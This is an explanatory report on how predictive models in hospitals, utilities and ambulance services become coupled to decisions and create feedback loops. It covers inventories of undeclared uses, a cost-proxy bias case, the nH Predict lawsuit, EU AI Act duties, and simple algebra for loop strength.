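# When predictive models drive decisions in critical services: finding, measuring and limiting unintended effects across the system

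## How a forecast becomes part of running a service

A predictive model is a program that estimates an unknown quantity from data. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, electricity companies to estimate tomorrow's demand or the length of a power cut, and emergency services to estimate how many calls will come in. Throughout the day, the people who run these services also decide where to send a vehicle, whom to treat first or which line to switch off. A forecast is of little use unless it informs a decision, so most predictive models in critical services end up informing at least one. Problems can arise when a model informs decisions its builders did not have in mind, or when those decisions change the quantity it estimates.

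### Prediction, decision, outcome, data

The process has four stages. A model produces a prediction. A person or a program makes a decision using the prediction. The decision and other factors produce an outcome, and staff or sensors record part of that outcome as data.

When people act on a forecast, their decisions can change the outcome it predicted, so the outcome is no longer a clean test of the forecast. Eclipse predictions avoid this problem because nobody's decisions affect the moon. In a hospital, suppose a model gives a patient a high risk of sepsis, a doctor starts antibiotics early, and the patient stays well. The record now shows a high-risk patient who stayed well, which makes the prediction look mistaken. A model that learns from enough such records will start to give similar patients low risk scores.

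The link between the model and the service is called coupling: a change in the model's output changes what the service does, whether or not anyone planned it. A forecast in a document that nobody opens has no coupling at all. If a manager copies the same forecast into a staff rota, it has some, and the manager is then a consumer of the model, which can mean any person, program or organisation that uses its output. (Some consumers are unknown to the model's owners, and finding them is a job in itself.)

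The four stages form a feedback loop when the recorded data go back into the model. The prediction changes decisions, the decisions change what happens, and the resulting data change later predictions. Researchers use the term performative prediction for prediction that changes the distribution of the data it predicts, meaning which values occur and how often. There is no loop if dispatchers ignore the forecast, if their actions don't affect the outcome, or if the records never return to the model. Even without a loop, a forecast can still have large effects on decisions and outcomes.

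### An invented ambulance service

Imagine an ambulance service that covers 40 districts. Its planning office has a model that forecasts how many calls each district will log next week. The office built the model for the yearly budget, where it added up the forecasts over 52 weeks and an error of a few calls in one district made no difference. The forecasts were good, so the office put them on a shared page. A dispatcher began to use the page to decide where idle vehicles should wait. Within some months, all the dispatchers were sending spare vehicles wherever the forecast was highest, although nobody had decided that a budget model should be used to position ambulances. The region's hospitals also found the page and began to set their emergency staffing by it.

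The invented service logs a call only when a crew reaches the patient, which completes the feedback loop. Crews reach nearly everyone when a vehicle waits nearby, but when the nearest vehicle is far off, some callers give up and have a relative drive them to hospital, so their calls are never logged. The log therefore contains more calls from places where vehicles wait, even if people fall ill at the same rate everywhere.

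Two of the invented districts, Eastgate and Millbrook, each have 100 emergencies a week. Last month Eastgate happened to log slightly more calls, so the dispatchers stationed their one spare vehicle there. Eastgate now logs 96 of its emergencies and Millbrook logs 88. The next forecast is based on the log, so it puts Eastgate eight calls ahead and the vehicle stays there. The following week's counts are again 96 and 88, so the forecast was accurate, and the dispatchers can cite the log to justify keeping the vehicle in Eastgate. But twelve more people a week from Millbrook make their own way to a hospital that planned its shifts around 88 Millbrook patients. Whether a gap like this settles or keeps growing depends on how strongly each forecast affects the next, which can be calculated.

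Often the model is simply wrong, which is a more familiar kind of failure than this one and has a different remedy. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, buys and generates power according to a forecast of demand. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, told journalists in September 2026 that a one-degree variance in the temperature forecast can swing demand by about 100 megawatts. She said a shortfall on a freezing or scorching day could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power, Utility Dive reported. A better forecast fixes this error, which the utility can easily find by comparing the forecast with actual demand.

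In other cases, people make a bad decision despite a correct forecast. Sean Burri, an engineer at the utility Dominion Energy, wrote in a May 2026 opinion piece for Utility Dive that engineers who cannot see why a model forecasts a 45-minute repair instead of a 60-minute one may ignore the output. If the 45-minute forecast was correct, a more accurate model would not have helped them.

Neither of these has happened in the invented ambulance service. The forecast matches the log, the dispatchers follow a sensible rule, and the hospitals staff for the demand they expect. An inspector who checked the model, the dispatch desk and the hospital rota separately could pass all three, and Millbrook would still get a worse service than Eastgate for reasons unrelated to Millbrook. Coupling makes this kind of failure possible, where the whole system behaves badly although each part works.

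The model forecasts logged calls. These were the right target for the budget, because a call that no crew attends costs the service very little. Although nobody changed the model, logged calls became the wrong target when dispatchers began using the forecast, because dispatchers need to know about emergencies.

### How far services already rely on such models

The best figures on the use of predictive models come from hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses the answers of 2,203 American hospitals to a national survey that ran from April to October 2025. Seventy per cent of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the likely course of their illness, 59% to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up, 53% to help with scheduling and 41% to recommend treatments. (The share using any predictive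 AI is 69% in the paper's table and 66% in its text, a difference too small to matter here.) Hospitals with at least one of the seven predictive uses listed had five on average.

Follow-up, scheduling and treatment are decisions. The most common use, inpatient risk, is only a prediction, and the survey did not cover how hospitals used the resulting score. A nurse might use it to decide how often to check on a patient, and a bed manager might use the same score to plan intensive care. Seventy per cent is therefore the share of hospitals with a certain kind of model, and the number of decisions that depend on those models could be much larger than the number of hospitals.

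A real forecast much like the invented ambulance one is in use in England. In December 2025 the UK government described a tool that forecasts how many people will come to emergency departments, in an announcement titled *Faster treatments and support for health workers*. Fifty National Health Service organisations were using it to plan shifts and bed space, with a total of 170 active users a month. Its inputs include temperature forecasts, the day of the week and hospital admissions. Admissions depend partly on bed space, since a ward with a free bed can take a patient whom a full ward would turn away, so some of the conditions for a feedback loop are present. However, the government reported no sign of one, and staffing probably affects how many people come to an emergency department much less than a nearby ambulance affects how many calls are logged.

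The evidence on electricity is broad but imprecise. Deloitte, a consultancy, surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned American utilities in April 2026 and found that every utility was piloting or deploying what it calls traditional AI, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*. The most mature uses were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, catching faults early and managing outages. However, the survey result doesn't separate small trials from daily reliance. Reports on particular uses are more informative. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, listed demand forecasting and deciding which maintenance to do first. Burri described dispatch centres that use predicted outage lengths both to order their repairs and to tell customers when power will return. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas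 grid operator, covers systems that give operators recommendations in real time, though it mixes current uses with potential ones.

In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered them to file a complete inventory of their AI uses. They must also report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission knew that utilities were using AI to model outages and electricity use, but it wrote that the actual extent "remains unclear", as quoted by Utility Dive. This uncertainty is a reason to treat the survey percentages with some caution.

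Emergency call centres seem to be further behind, at least with prediction. Carey (*Survey*, December 2026) reported that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded thought it should start with routine work such as transcribing calls, translating, and handling non-emergency calls. None of these tasks is forecasting, and the 42% figure is not evidence that real dispatchers position vehicles the way the invented ones do.

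### Does the model change, or the service around it?

Anna Corsaro, an analyst with a background in intelligence and security, argues in her Homeland Security Today essay *When Models Reshape Systems* that once staff treat a model as their reference point, they reorganise their decisions around it, which creates weaknesses even when nothing malfunctions. In one of her examples, analysts at a maritime operations centre start from a model's ranking of risky vessels. Over time, they come to rely on the ranking for their first view of the situation and use their own judgement to check it. The better the model usually performs, the less able they are to step in when it fails. She also argues that small changes in a score can have outsized effects. For example, a slight shift in how a model triages emergency calls can lead operators to escalate more of them, which overloads some units and reduces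 cover across a region.

Another HSToday article, *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, describes how people gradually let decision-support tools determine their decisions, creating dependencies that are rarely written down. The dispatchers in the invented service came to rely on the budget forecast in this way.

The argument is plausible, but Corsaro offers no evidence for it, only hypothetical cases. A triage model "may begin" to favour certain incidents in a heatwave, and a chemical plant's hazard model may overreact to humidity, but she names no plant, date or measured effect. The essay is useful as a list of things to look for, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

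Corsaro repeatedly describes models as reorganising themselves in use, for instance a flight-path model that is "reorganizing its internal weighting" of turbulence and wind during unstable weather. Whether this can happen depends on the model. A model turns inputs into an output using parameters, which are numbers that its builders set by training it on past data. In a fixed model, the parameters stay the same until someone installs a new version, so the model cannot change its weighting during a storm. In an updating model, new data change the parameters, perhaps every night or continuously. The British emergency-department tool appears to be an updating model, since the UK government describes it as "constantly trained", though without giving a schedule.

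A fixed model can appear to change when its inputs move into a new range. Suppose a hazard model's score does not respond to humidity below 80% but rises steeply above that. In the first very damp week, the humidity sensor seems to matter more than before, and engineers may conclude that the model has changed. Its parameters θ are the same, but the input x is now in a range where humidity affects the score.

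An investigator can rerun a fixed model on last month's inputs and get last month's outputs back, provided the model has no deliberate randomness. The investigator can also run data from an old heatwave through it before the next heatwave comes. For an updating model, both tests also require a saved copy of the parameters as they stood at the time. When a fixed model's output can't be reproduced, the cause will often be missing documentation or insufficient logging, although Corsaro says that the loss of visibility is not a matter of either. Missing logs seem to be a real problem. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

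Her other claim, that the work reorganises itself around the model, can hold even if the model never changes. Suppose the invented ambulance service replaces its model with a fixed rule that forecasts a district's calls for next week as the average of its last four weeks of logged calls. After four weeks with the spare vehicle in Eastgate, the forecasts are 96 and 88, and the vehicle stays. The inputs alone are enough to create the feedback loop, though a model that updates would add a second path through its parameters.

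Small differences in the forecast also continue to have outsized effects, because the invented service has only one spare vehicle and cannot divide it. If the forecast is 92.1 calls in one district and 92.0 in another, the first district gets the vehicle.

A service can still change a great deal when there is no feedback loop, as with a fixed model that forecasts only from population and weather, which ambulances do not affect. Dispatchers who used to glance at the forecast begin to follow it every time. New recruits rely on it and never learn the districts. A hospital drops a night shift because the forecast for its area has been low all year, and people in Millbrook get used to driving to hospital. After two years, switching the forecast off would do harm that it could not have done in the first week, even though the model has not changed.

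*Mapping Exposure*, the fifth part of Corsaro's series in HSToday, concludes that periodic compliance checks and static documents cannot detect how models reorganise workflows. This is a fair criticism of an auditor who only compares model versions, since the versions in this case are identical, but it is too pessimistic about oversight in general. An auditor who spent one shift at the invented service's dispatch desk and asked the dispatchers how they choose where a vehicle waits would probably hear about the forecast within an hour.

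## Finding every use of the predictions

An auditor at the invented dispatch desk would soon hear that dispatchers use the budget forecast to position vehicles. The dispatchers may not know that the region's hospitals also use it to set staffing, so the auditor could spend a full shift there and miss that use. A fairly complete list of uses matters because nobody can calculate a feedback loop, or judge what would happen if the forecast stopped, without knowing who acts on it.

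### Undeclared consumers

A team often writes a model's predictions to files or logs that others in the company can read. Another team may then feed those predictions into its own system without telling anyone. The model's owners can no longer change the model safely, even to improve it, because they don't know what they might break. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls the other team's system an undeclared consumer. The paper, by a group of Google engineers, is about technical debt, the future maintenance work a team creates when it builds something quickly.

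The paper draws on its authors' experience and doesn't count how often this happens. It is also about programs that read other programs' output, but in a hospital or a dispatch room many consumers of the predictions are people, who are harder to trace.

Sculley and colleagues also described a problem that can arise when people correct a prediction they don't own. Suppose an analyst at the invented hospital notices that 100 patients a week arrive from Millbrook when the forecast is 88. She adds 12 to the published figure, and her staffing plan is right. Later the planning office learns about the callers who give up, and it corrects its model to forecast all 100 emergencies. The analyst still adds 12, so the more accurate forecast makes her staffing plan worse, and the hospital staffs for 112 patients when only 100 arrive.

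Sculley and colleagues used the term correction cascade for a stack of models in which each learns a small correction to the one below. They warned that it can reach a deadlock, where improving any single part makes the whole system worse. Their remedy is to build the correction into the original model, or else to accept the cost of a separate one. (The term has since loosened. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) it covers any fix to a model that causes new defects elsewhere, so it is worth asking what someone means by it.)

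A consumer can fail even if it doesn't correct the predictions it uses. If the invented planning office starts publishing calls per day instead of calls per week, Eastgate's figure drops from 96 to 13.7. A person would notice, but a hospital program that opens an extra bay whenever the figure passes 95 would never open it again. Sculley and colleagues called an input like this an unstable data dependency because its behaviour changes over time, either because another team owns it or because the model that produces it is being updated.

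### The search-query classifier

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes a case where an undeclared consumer creates a feedback loop. A team at a search company builds a classifier, a model that here estimates the probability that a search query has commercial intent. The team wants it for offline work, such as forecasting how fast different kinds of query will grow. One input is the expected cost of a click, the average amount advertisers pay when someone clicks an advertisement shown for that query. This input is sensible because advertisers will pay more to reach people who are about to buy something.

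Retraining the classifier takes a lot of work because people have to label the training examples by hand, so the team regularly refreshes the inputs but does not change the model.

Then the engineers who choose which advertisements to show hear about the classifier and decide to look for more candidate advertisements whenever a query's commercial probability is above some threshold. More candidates mean more competition in the auction, so the price of a click goes up. At the next refresh, the classifier takes in the higher price and raises its estimate. The effect can grow with each refresh. Similarly, a query that the classifier wrongly scores low attracts fewer advertisements, so its clicks get cheaper and its score falls further.

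Neither team has acted unreasonably, and Chamandy and colleagues were careful not to call the second team's use an abuse. They introduced the example with "suppose", though, and did not report that it had happened. It shows that the mechanism is possible but gives no evidence of how common such loops are.

The structure is the same as in the ambulance service, with click costs in place of logged calls. It also adds something to what an inventory has to contain. Suppose an auditor learns that the advertising system reads the classifier's output. That is an undeclared consumer, but it isn't yet a loop. To see the loop, the auditor also has to know that click cost is one of the classifier's inputs and that the advertising system can move it. So an inventory needs the model's inputs as well as its uses, and for each use somebody has to ask whether the decision can change any of those inputs.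 (Chamandy and colleagues also proposed adding random noise to the published predictions, which can expose uses that nobody declared.)

### Taking the inventory

The work starts with a list of outputs rather than models, because one model can publish its predictions in several places. The invented ambulance model has four outputs: a shared page, the database table behind it, a spreadsheet sent to the finance department every Monday, and an archive of old forecasts. A consumer could be using any of these.

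The auditor then collects the access logs for each output to see who or what has been reading it. A request at exactly 06:00 every day probably comes from a program. A cluster of page views at the start of each shift suggests dispatchers, and an address outside the organisation might be a hospital. The logs need to go back a long way, because a planner who opens the forecast once a quarter has about a one in three chance of appearing in a 30-day log (30 days out of 91), and someone who uses it once a year for the winter plan has about a one in twelve chance.

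An access log identifies only the first reader. If a hospital analyst downloads the forecast and pastes it into a spreadsheet that six wards open, the log shows her download but not the wards' use of it. The auditor has to ask each reader where the numbers go next, until the trail reaches a decision or ends.

Interviews start from the decisions and work back to the predictions. It is better to ask a dispatcher to go through the last time she moved a vehicle and show what she looked at first than to ask whether she uses the planning model. She may know the model only as the Monday page and honestly answer no. The auditor can also ask what colleagues pass on at handover, what is pinned to the wall, and what she would do if the page were blank tomorrow. These questions bring to light spreadsheets, printouts and screenshots, as well as rules of thumb. A dispatcher who says that Eastgate is always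 busier may have learned that from the forecast a year ago, and she will keep acting on it even if the page disappears. People will hide a tool they expect to lose, so the auditor should explain that the aim is to list uses, not to punish anyone for them.

Comparing the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many uses both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose the logs show 10 uses and the interviews show 9, with 6 on both lists, so the auditor has found 13 in all. The interviews found 6 of the 10 uses in the logs, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all uses, the total is 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15, and two are still missing. That assumption is shaky. Programs appear in logs but rarely come up in conversation, which makes the estimate too high. Both searches may miss a screenshot in a private group chat, which makes it too low. The estimate is therefore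 useful mainly for deciding whether to keep looking.

For each use, the auditor records the decision it informs, the delay between the forecast and the decision, the fallback if the forecast is missing or wrong, and the owner, meaning the person who answers for the decision. The invented service's inventory might look like this:

| Use of the forecast | How the auditor found it | Decision | Delay | Fallback | Owner |
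|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Planning office declared it | How many crews to fund | Months | Last year's call log | Head of planning |
| Positioning vehicles | Page views at shift changes, then interviews | Where the spare vehicle waits | Minutes | Dispatchers' own knowledge of the districts | Nobody |
| Hospital staffing | Requests from an outside address | How many emergency staff to put on each shift | Two weeks | The hospital's own arrival counts | Each hospital's rota manager |
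| Volunteer first-aiders | Interviews only: a screenshot in a group chat | Which evenings to be on standby | A few days | None | Nobody |

The delay determines how a change in the forecast spreads. Dispatchers react within minutes, and their reaction appears in the call log by the following week. A hospital that fixes its shifts two weeks ahead cannot react to a sudden change, so it will staff for the old forecast while the ambulances follow the new one. A fallback can also weaken over time, as the dispatchers' own knowledge does once new recruits rely on the page.

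The two rows without an owner are the ones to deal with first, because nobody decided on those uses and so no one is responsible for noticing if they go wrong.

Switching the page off for a day to see who complains, instead of doing this search, would miss some uses of the predictions because only people who notice the shutdown will complain. A program that keeps using last week's figure won't report a problem, and a patient whose ambulance comes from further away because of the shutdown won't complain either.

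### What access controls, versions and lineage tools miss

Undeclared consumers are hard to detect, according to Sculley and colleagues, unless the builders of a system guard against them from the start, for instance by restricting access. If every reader has to register and state a purpose, the owners get much of the inventory without searching. But access control checks who is reading, and the trouble often comes from a change in what they use the predictions for. The dispatchers in the invented example worked for the ambulance service and were allowed to open the page. A registered reader can also retype a number or forward a screenshot. Strict controls give people a reason to do this, so the number of unlisted uses may grow even as the list gets tidier.

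Versioned outputs protect consumers from silent changes. The owners publish version 3 of the forecast, leave it unchanged, and let each consumer move to version 4 after testing it. The hospital program that looks for a figure above 95 would have kept receiving weekly figures. Versions also help the owners find consumers they should talk to, because some will still be requesting version 3 after the announced move. But as Sculley and colleagues pointed out, old versions go stale, and someone has to maintain several at once. In a critical service, two consumers may also plan for the same night from different versions. Freezing a version also doesn't stop feedback through the call log.

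Lineage tools record which tables, reports and models draw on which data. Compilers have long been able to list everything a program depends on, but in 2015 Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools were far less common for data. They described one at Google in which engineers annotated each data source so that automatic checks could work out the full tree of dependencies. Of the three methods, lineage tools are the best at finding the programs inside one organisation that use the predictions. They cannot trace data that leave the systems they cover, for example in a phone call, in a photograph of a screen or for another organisation's hospital.

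A lineage tool also misses every link that runs through the outside world. In the search example, it could draw the arrows from click costs to the classifier and from the classifier to the advertising system. It would miss the arrow from the advertising system back to click costs, because that link is an auction among advertisers, not a data transfer. In the ambulance service, the missing arrow goes from the waiting vehicle to the caller who doesn't give up. Somebody who understands the service has to draw these arrows by hand.

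Labeling the predictions takes little effort and helps with all of this. Sculley and colleagues suggested that a prediction should carry information about the model that made it and how to use it. The invented page could have the line "logged calls, for budgeting; undercounts districts far from a vehicle" printed next to the figures, so that a screenshot of them would include it.

### When predicted cost stood in for medical need

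Even a complete list of uses may not show that a model predicts something other than what the decision requires. A well-documented example comes from American health systems, which use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they should join.

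The score predicted how much the patient's care would cost, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But the hospital was using it to decide who was sick enough to need help, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more chronic illnesses. This gap arose because Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in medical costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly due to poorer access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

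These results are measurements, but they come from one hospital, and a count of chronic illnesses is an imperfect measure of need. They led the researchers to work with the manufacturer to change the target so that the model predicted a combination of cost and health. The excess of illness among Black patients at a given score then fell by 84%.

Everyone knew that the score was used to select patients for the programme, so the programme was not an undeclared consumer. An inventory with only the columns above would have listed this use without showing the problem. Two more columns would have shown it, one for what the model predicts and one for what the people making the decision need to know. For this product, the entries would be "cost" and "illness". For vehicle positioning in the invented service, they would be "logged calls" and "emergencies". Where the two quantities differ, someone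 has to find out for which people they differ most.

### The dispute over nH Predict

A prediction can also drive a decision without any program passing it along, if managers judge their staff by how closely they follow it. Families allege, among other things, that this happened with nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The case is still in court, so this remains an allegation.

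Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, describes the tool and the lawsuit in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built the tool, which compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023, his estate became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action.

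The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's policies promised decisions based on doctors' judgement, but that it used nH Predict instead to deny care. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. The "90% error rate" that circulates online comes from this allegation, but the figure covers only denials that were appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, 18 of them successful, and these results wouldn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The patients who appealed may have had the strongest cases, or the others may have had equally strong cases but been too ill to pursue them. An overturned denial also shows only that the decision was wrong, and the estimate of days may still have been right.

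According to Potter, internal documents show that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target worked as described, the prediction would have largely determined the length of stay even if a physician signed every decision. The recorded stays would also have matched the predictions closely, making the tool look very accurate. An inventory based on access logs or lineage tools would miss this use of the predictions, because they influenced decisions through staff appraisals.

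UnitedHealth rejects the central claim that the tool makes coverage determinations. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026) records that the company calls this a "faulty premise". Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left the question for a later stage. So far, the court has mostly decided which claims may proceed and which documents the company must hand over. An earlier ruling found that federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but it allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed.

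Elkins ordered the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over its internal AI Review Board's records about the tool, and appraisal and pay records for the staff who recommend how much care to cover. It does not have to disclose the source code or the data. In effect, the plaintiffs are slowly assembling an inventory entry years after the event. The company told the court that thousands of staff are involved in decisions to end coverage.

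Elkins also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time.

There will be no answer soon, because under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) the case should not be ready for trial until around December 6, 2027. The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat it as a class action. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs opposed this in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), arguing that the company had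 known for more than two years that they were claiming for overpaid premiums.

### When a new use brings new legal duties

The surviving claims in the nH Predict case are based on the insurer's own documents, in which it told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The claims don't depend on any law about AI. Any organisation that puts a prediction to a new use could be in the same position, so it should check what it has already promised patients or customers about who decides.

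Under Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation takes on the duties of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system already on the market or in service and the change makes the system high-risk. A provider is whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. The original provider must supply information and help, unless it had clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. This is a good reason to include such a statement in the documentation of a budget model.

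Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its critical-infrastructure category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A demand forecast that a utility uses to buy power is probably not a safety component. The same forecast might become one if operators began using it to decide which lines to switch off to protect the grid. Ambulance dispatch comes under a separate entry, which covers systems that classify emergency calls or that dispatch emergency services and set their priorities.

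If the invented service were in the EU, its budget forecast would not at first be a use on the list, but the dispatchers' use of it would be closer to one. Lawyers could argue over whether choosing where an idle vehicle waits counts as dispatching, and whether a habit that nobody approved changes a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider specifies in its documentation. The service built its own model, so it would be the provider in any case. Article 25 matters more to an organisation that buys a model for one job and uses it for another.

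The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Under its original text, Article 25 and the duties for Annex III systems apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Annex III duties to December 2, 2027 at the latest. An organisation should therefore take its deadline from the current amended text, not from older summaries.

Very simple models may fall outside the Act. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude basic predictors such as a historical average. If the invented service switched to its four-week average, the Act would probably no longer apply, but Millbrook would be no better off.

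Official guidance for infrastructure operators is broader in some ways, but it isn't binding. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security agency and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, establish a good case for each use, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe way to fail. They also advise asking suppliers where their products contain AI. This fills a gap in the procedure above, because an inventory that starts from an organisation's own models won't include a prediction built into a purchased control system. But the guidance is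 about putting AI into control systems, so an operator who follows it could easily miss a forecast that reaches a control room as a screenshot.

New York, by contrast, has ordered its electricity, gas and water utilities to provide an inventory, giving them 60 days from September 17, 2026 to respond. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the Public Service Commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks, Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reported. National Grid, one of the larger companies, said it would provide the inventory, according to The News International.

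The commission was right to ask for uses as well as models, and to define AI broadly, as machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, that definition includes a four-week average. Utilities must also state whether each model is generative or an older kind of machine learning, but this is of little help here because it doesn't show who acts on the output. Most of the risks the commission listed, such as hallucinations, misconfiguration and cyberattacks, are faults in a system or attacks on it, and these categories don't include harmful links between two working systems.

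The greater difficulty is that a utility can report only the uses it knows about. If the invented ambulance service had received such an order, its planning office would have written "annual budget" and believed the answer complete. The commission could better judge what is missing by asking each utility how it searched, how far back its logs went, and whether anyone had talked to the control room staff.

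## Calculating how predictions change what they predict

An inventory shows where a feedback loop could run, but some loops are too weak to matter. In the invented example, the dispatchers' use of the forecast might change next week's figure by a tenth of a call or by fifty calls. In simple cases, one line of algebra gives the size of the effect. But someone first has to work out what kind of loop it is, because quite different events can leave the same pattern in the records.

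### What sort of loop is it?

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if acting on it makes the outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of each. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient will probably die, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff can arrange extra care after discharge that keeps the patient out of hospital.

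With selective recording, the outcome may not change, but the service sees outcomes only where it acted. A bank that lends on a model's advice learns which of its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned away would have. The loop in Eastgate and Millbrook is an example, because more of Millbrook's emergencies than Eastgate's are missing from the log.

An auditor can't tell selective recording from a self-fulfilling forecast using the call log alone, because in either case logged calls rise where the forecast was high. The auditor needs a count that doesn't depend on where the vehicles waited. Hospitals in the invented region record every patient's home address, however the patient arrived, and they count 100 emergencies a week from each district. If the hospitals had also begun to see more patients from Eastgate after the vehicle moved there, the forecast would probably have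 been changing events as well as the log.

A self-defeating loop can easily look like a bad model, as with the sepsis patient who stayed well after early antibiotics. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the better the treatment works, the less accurate the model can seem. One clue to such a loop is that the model seems to overestimate risk only among patients whose doctors acted, although doctors don't choose those patients at random.

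### A single loop

Eastgate and Millbrook compete for one vehicle, which makes them an awkward place to start calculating. Take a third invented district, Fernhill, which is rural and has 150 emergencies a week. Waits are long there and many callers give up. Suppose the service now has several spare vehicles and shares out their hours in line with the forecast, so that a slightly higher forecast brings slightly more cover. Each week's log becomes the next week's forecast, and the figures follow this rule:

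next forecast = underlying term + k × current forecast

The underlying term stands for everything that doesn't depend on the forecast. The feedback strength, k, is how much the next forecast changes when the current published forecast changes by one unit. In Fernhill, the underlying term is 70 and k is 0.3. If the planning office publishes a forecast ten calls too high, the extra cover lets crews reach three callers who would otherwise have given up, so the next forecast is three calls too high.

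The value k = 0.3 is the product of two effects. For example, each extra forecast call might bring half an hour of vehicle time, and each extra hour might add 0.6 of a call to the log, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If dispatchers stop following the forecast, or extra cover stops affecting the log, k falls to zero.

A forecast of 110 leads to 70 + 0.3 × 110 = 103, then to 100.9 and 100.3. The forecast settles at 100, the only value that matches its own result, since 70 + 0.3 × 100 = 100. In general, it settles at the underlying term divided by (1 − k), here 70 ÷ 0.7. A one-off mistake fades quickly because only 30% of it carries over each week.

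A lasting change grows instead. Suppose a new housing estate adds ten calls a week to Fernhill's underlying term. The forecast rises to 10 calls above its original level, then 13, then 13.9, and settles at 10 ÷ (1 − k) = 14.3 above it. The additional 4.3 calls come from people who were already falling ill but did not previously appear in the log. A planner who reads the log as a measure of need will think need has grown by 14.3 calls.

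(In a real service nobody hands the planner a value for k. Past data alone won't supply it, because a district with more emergencies has both higher forecasts and higher logs, so estimating it takes deliberate small changes to the live forecast.)

### Several loops at once

The inventory of the invented service listed more than one group acting on the forecast. Suppose the dispatchers now follow it more closely, and their loop has a strength of 0.5. The hospitals also add staff when Fernhill's forecast is high, so crews hand over their patients sooner and reach more callers. That loop has a strength of 0.4. Both groups act on the same published figure and affect the same log, so their strengths add to give 0.9.

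| Loops running in Fernhill | k | A lasting rise of one call becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers only | 0.5 | 2 calls |
| Hospitals only | 0.4 | 1.67 calls |
| Dispatchers and hospitals | 0.9 | 10 calls |
| Dispatchers, hospitals and volunteers | 1.1 | No settling point |

If the dispatch office and the hospitals each tested their own loop with the other switched off, they would find that it roughly doubles a change, which sounds tolerable. Neither would learn from its test that the two loops together multiply a change by ten. The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − k), which rises steeply as k approaches 1, so a loop that has little effect alone can greatly increase the total when other loops are already running.

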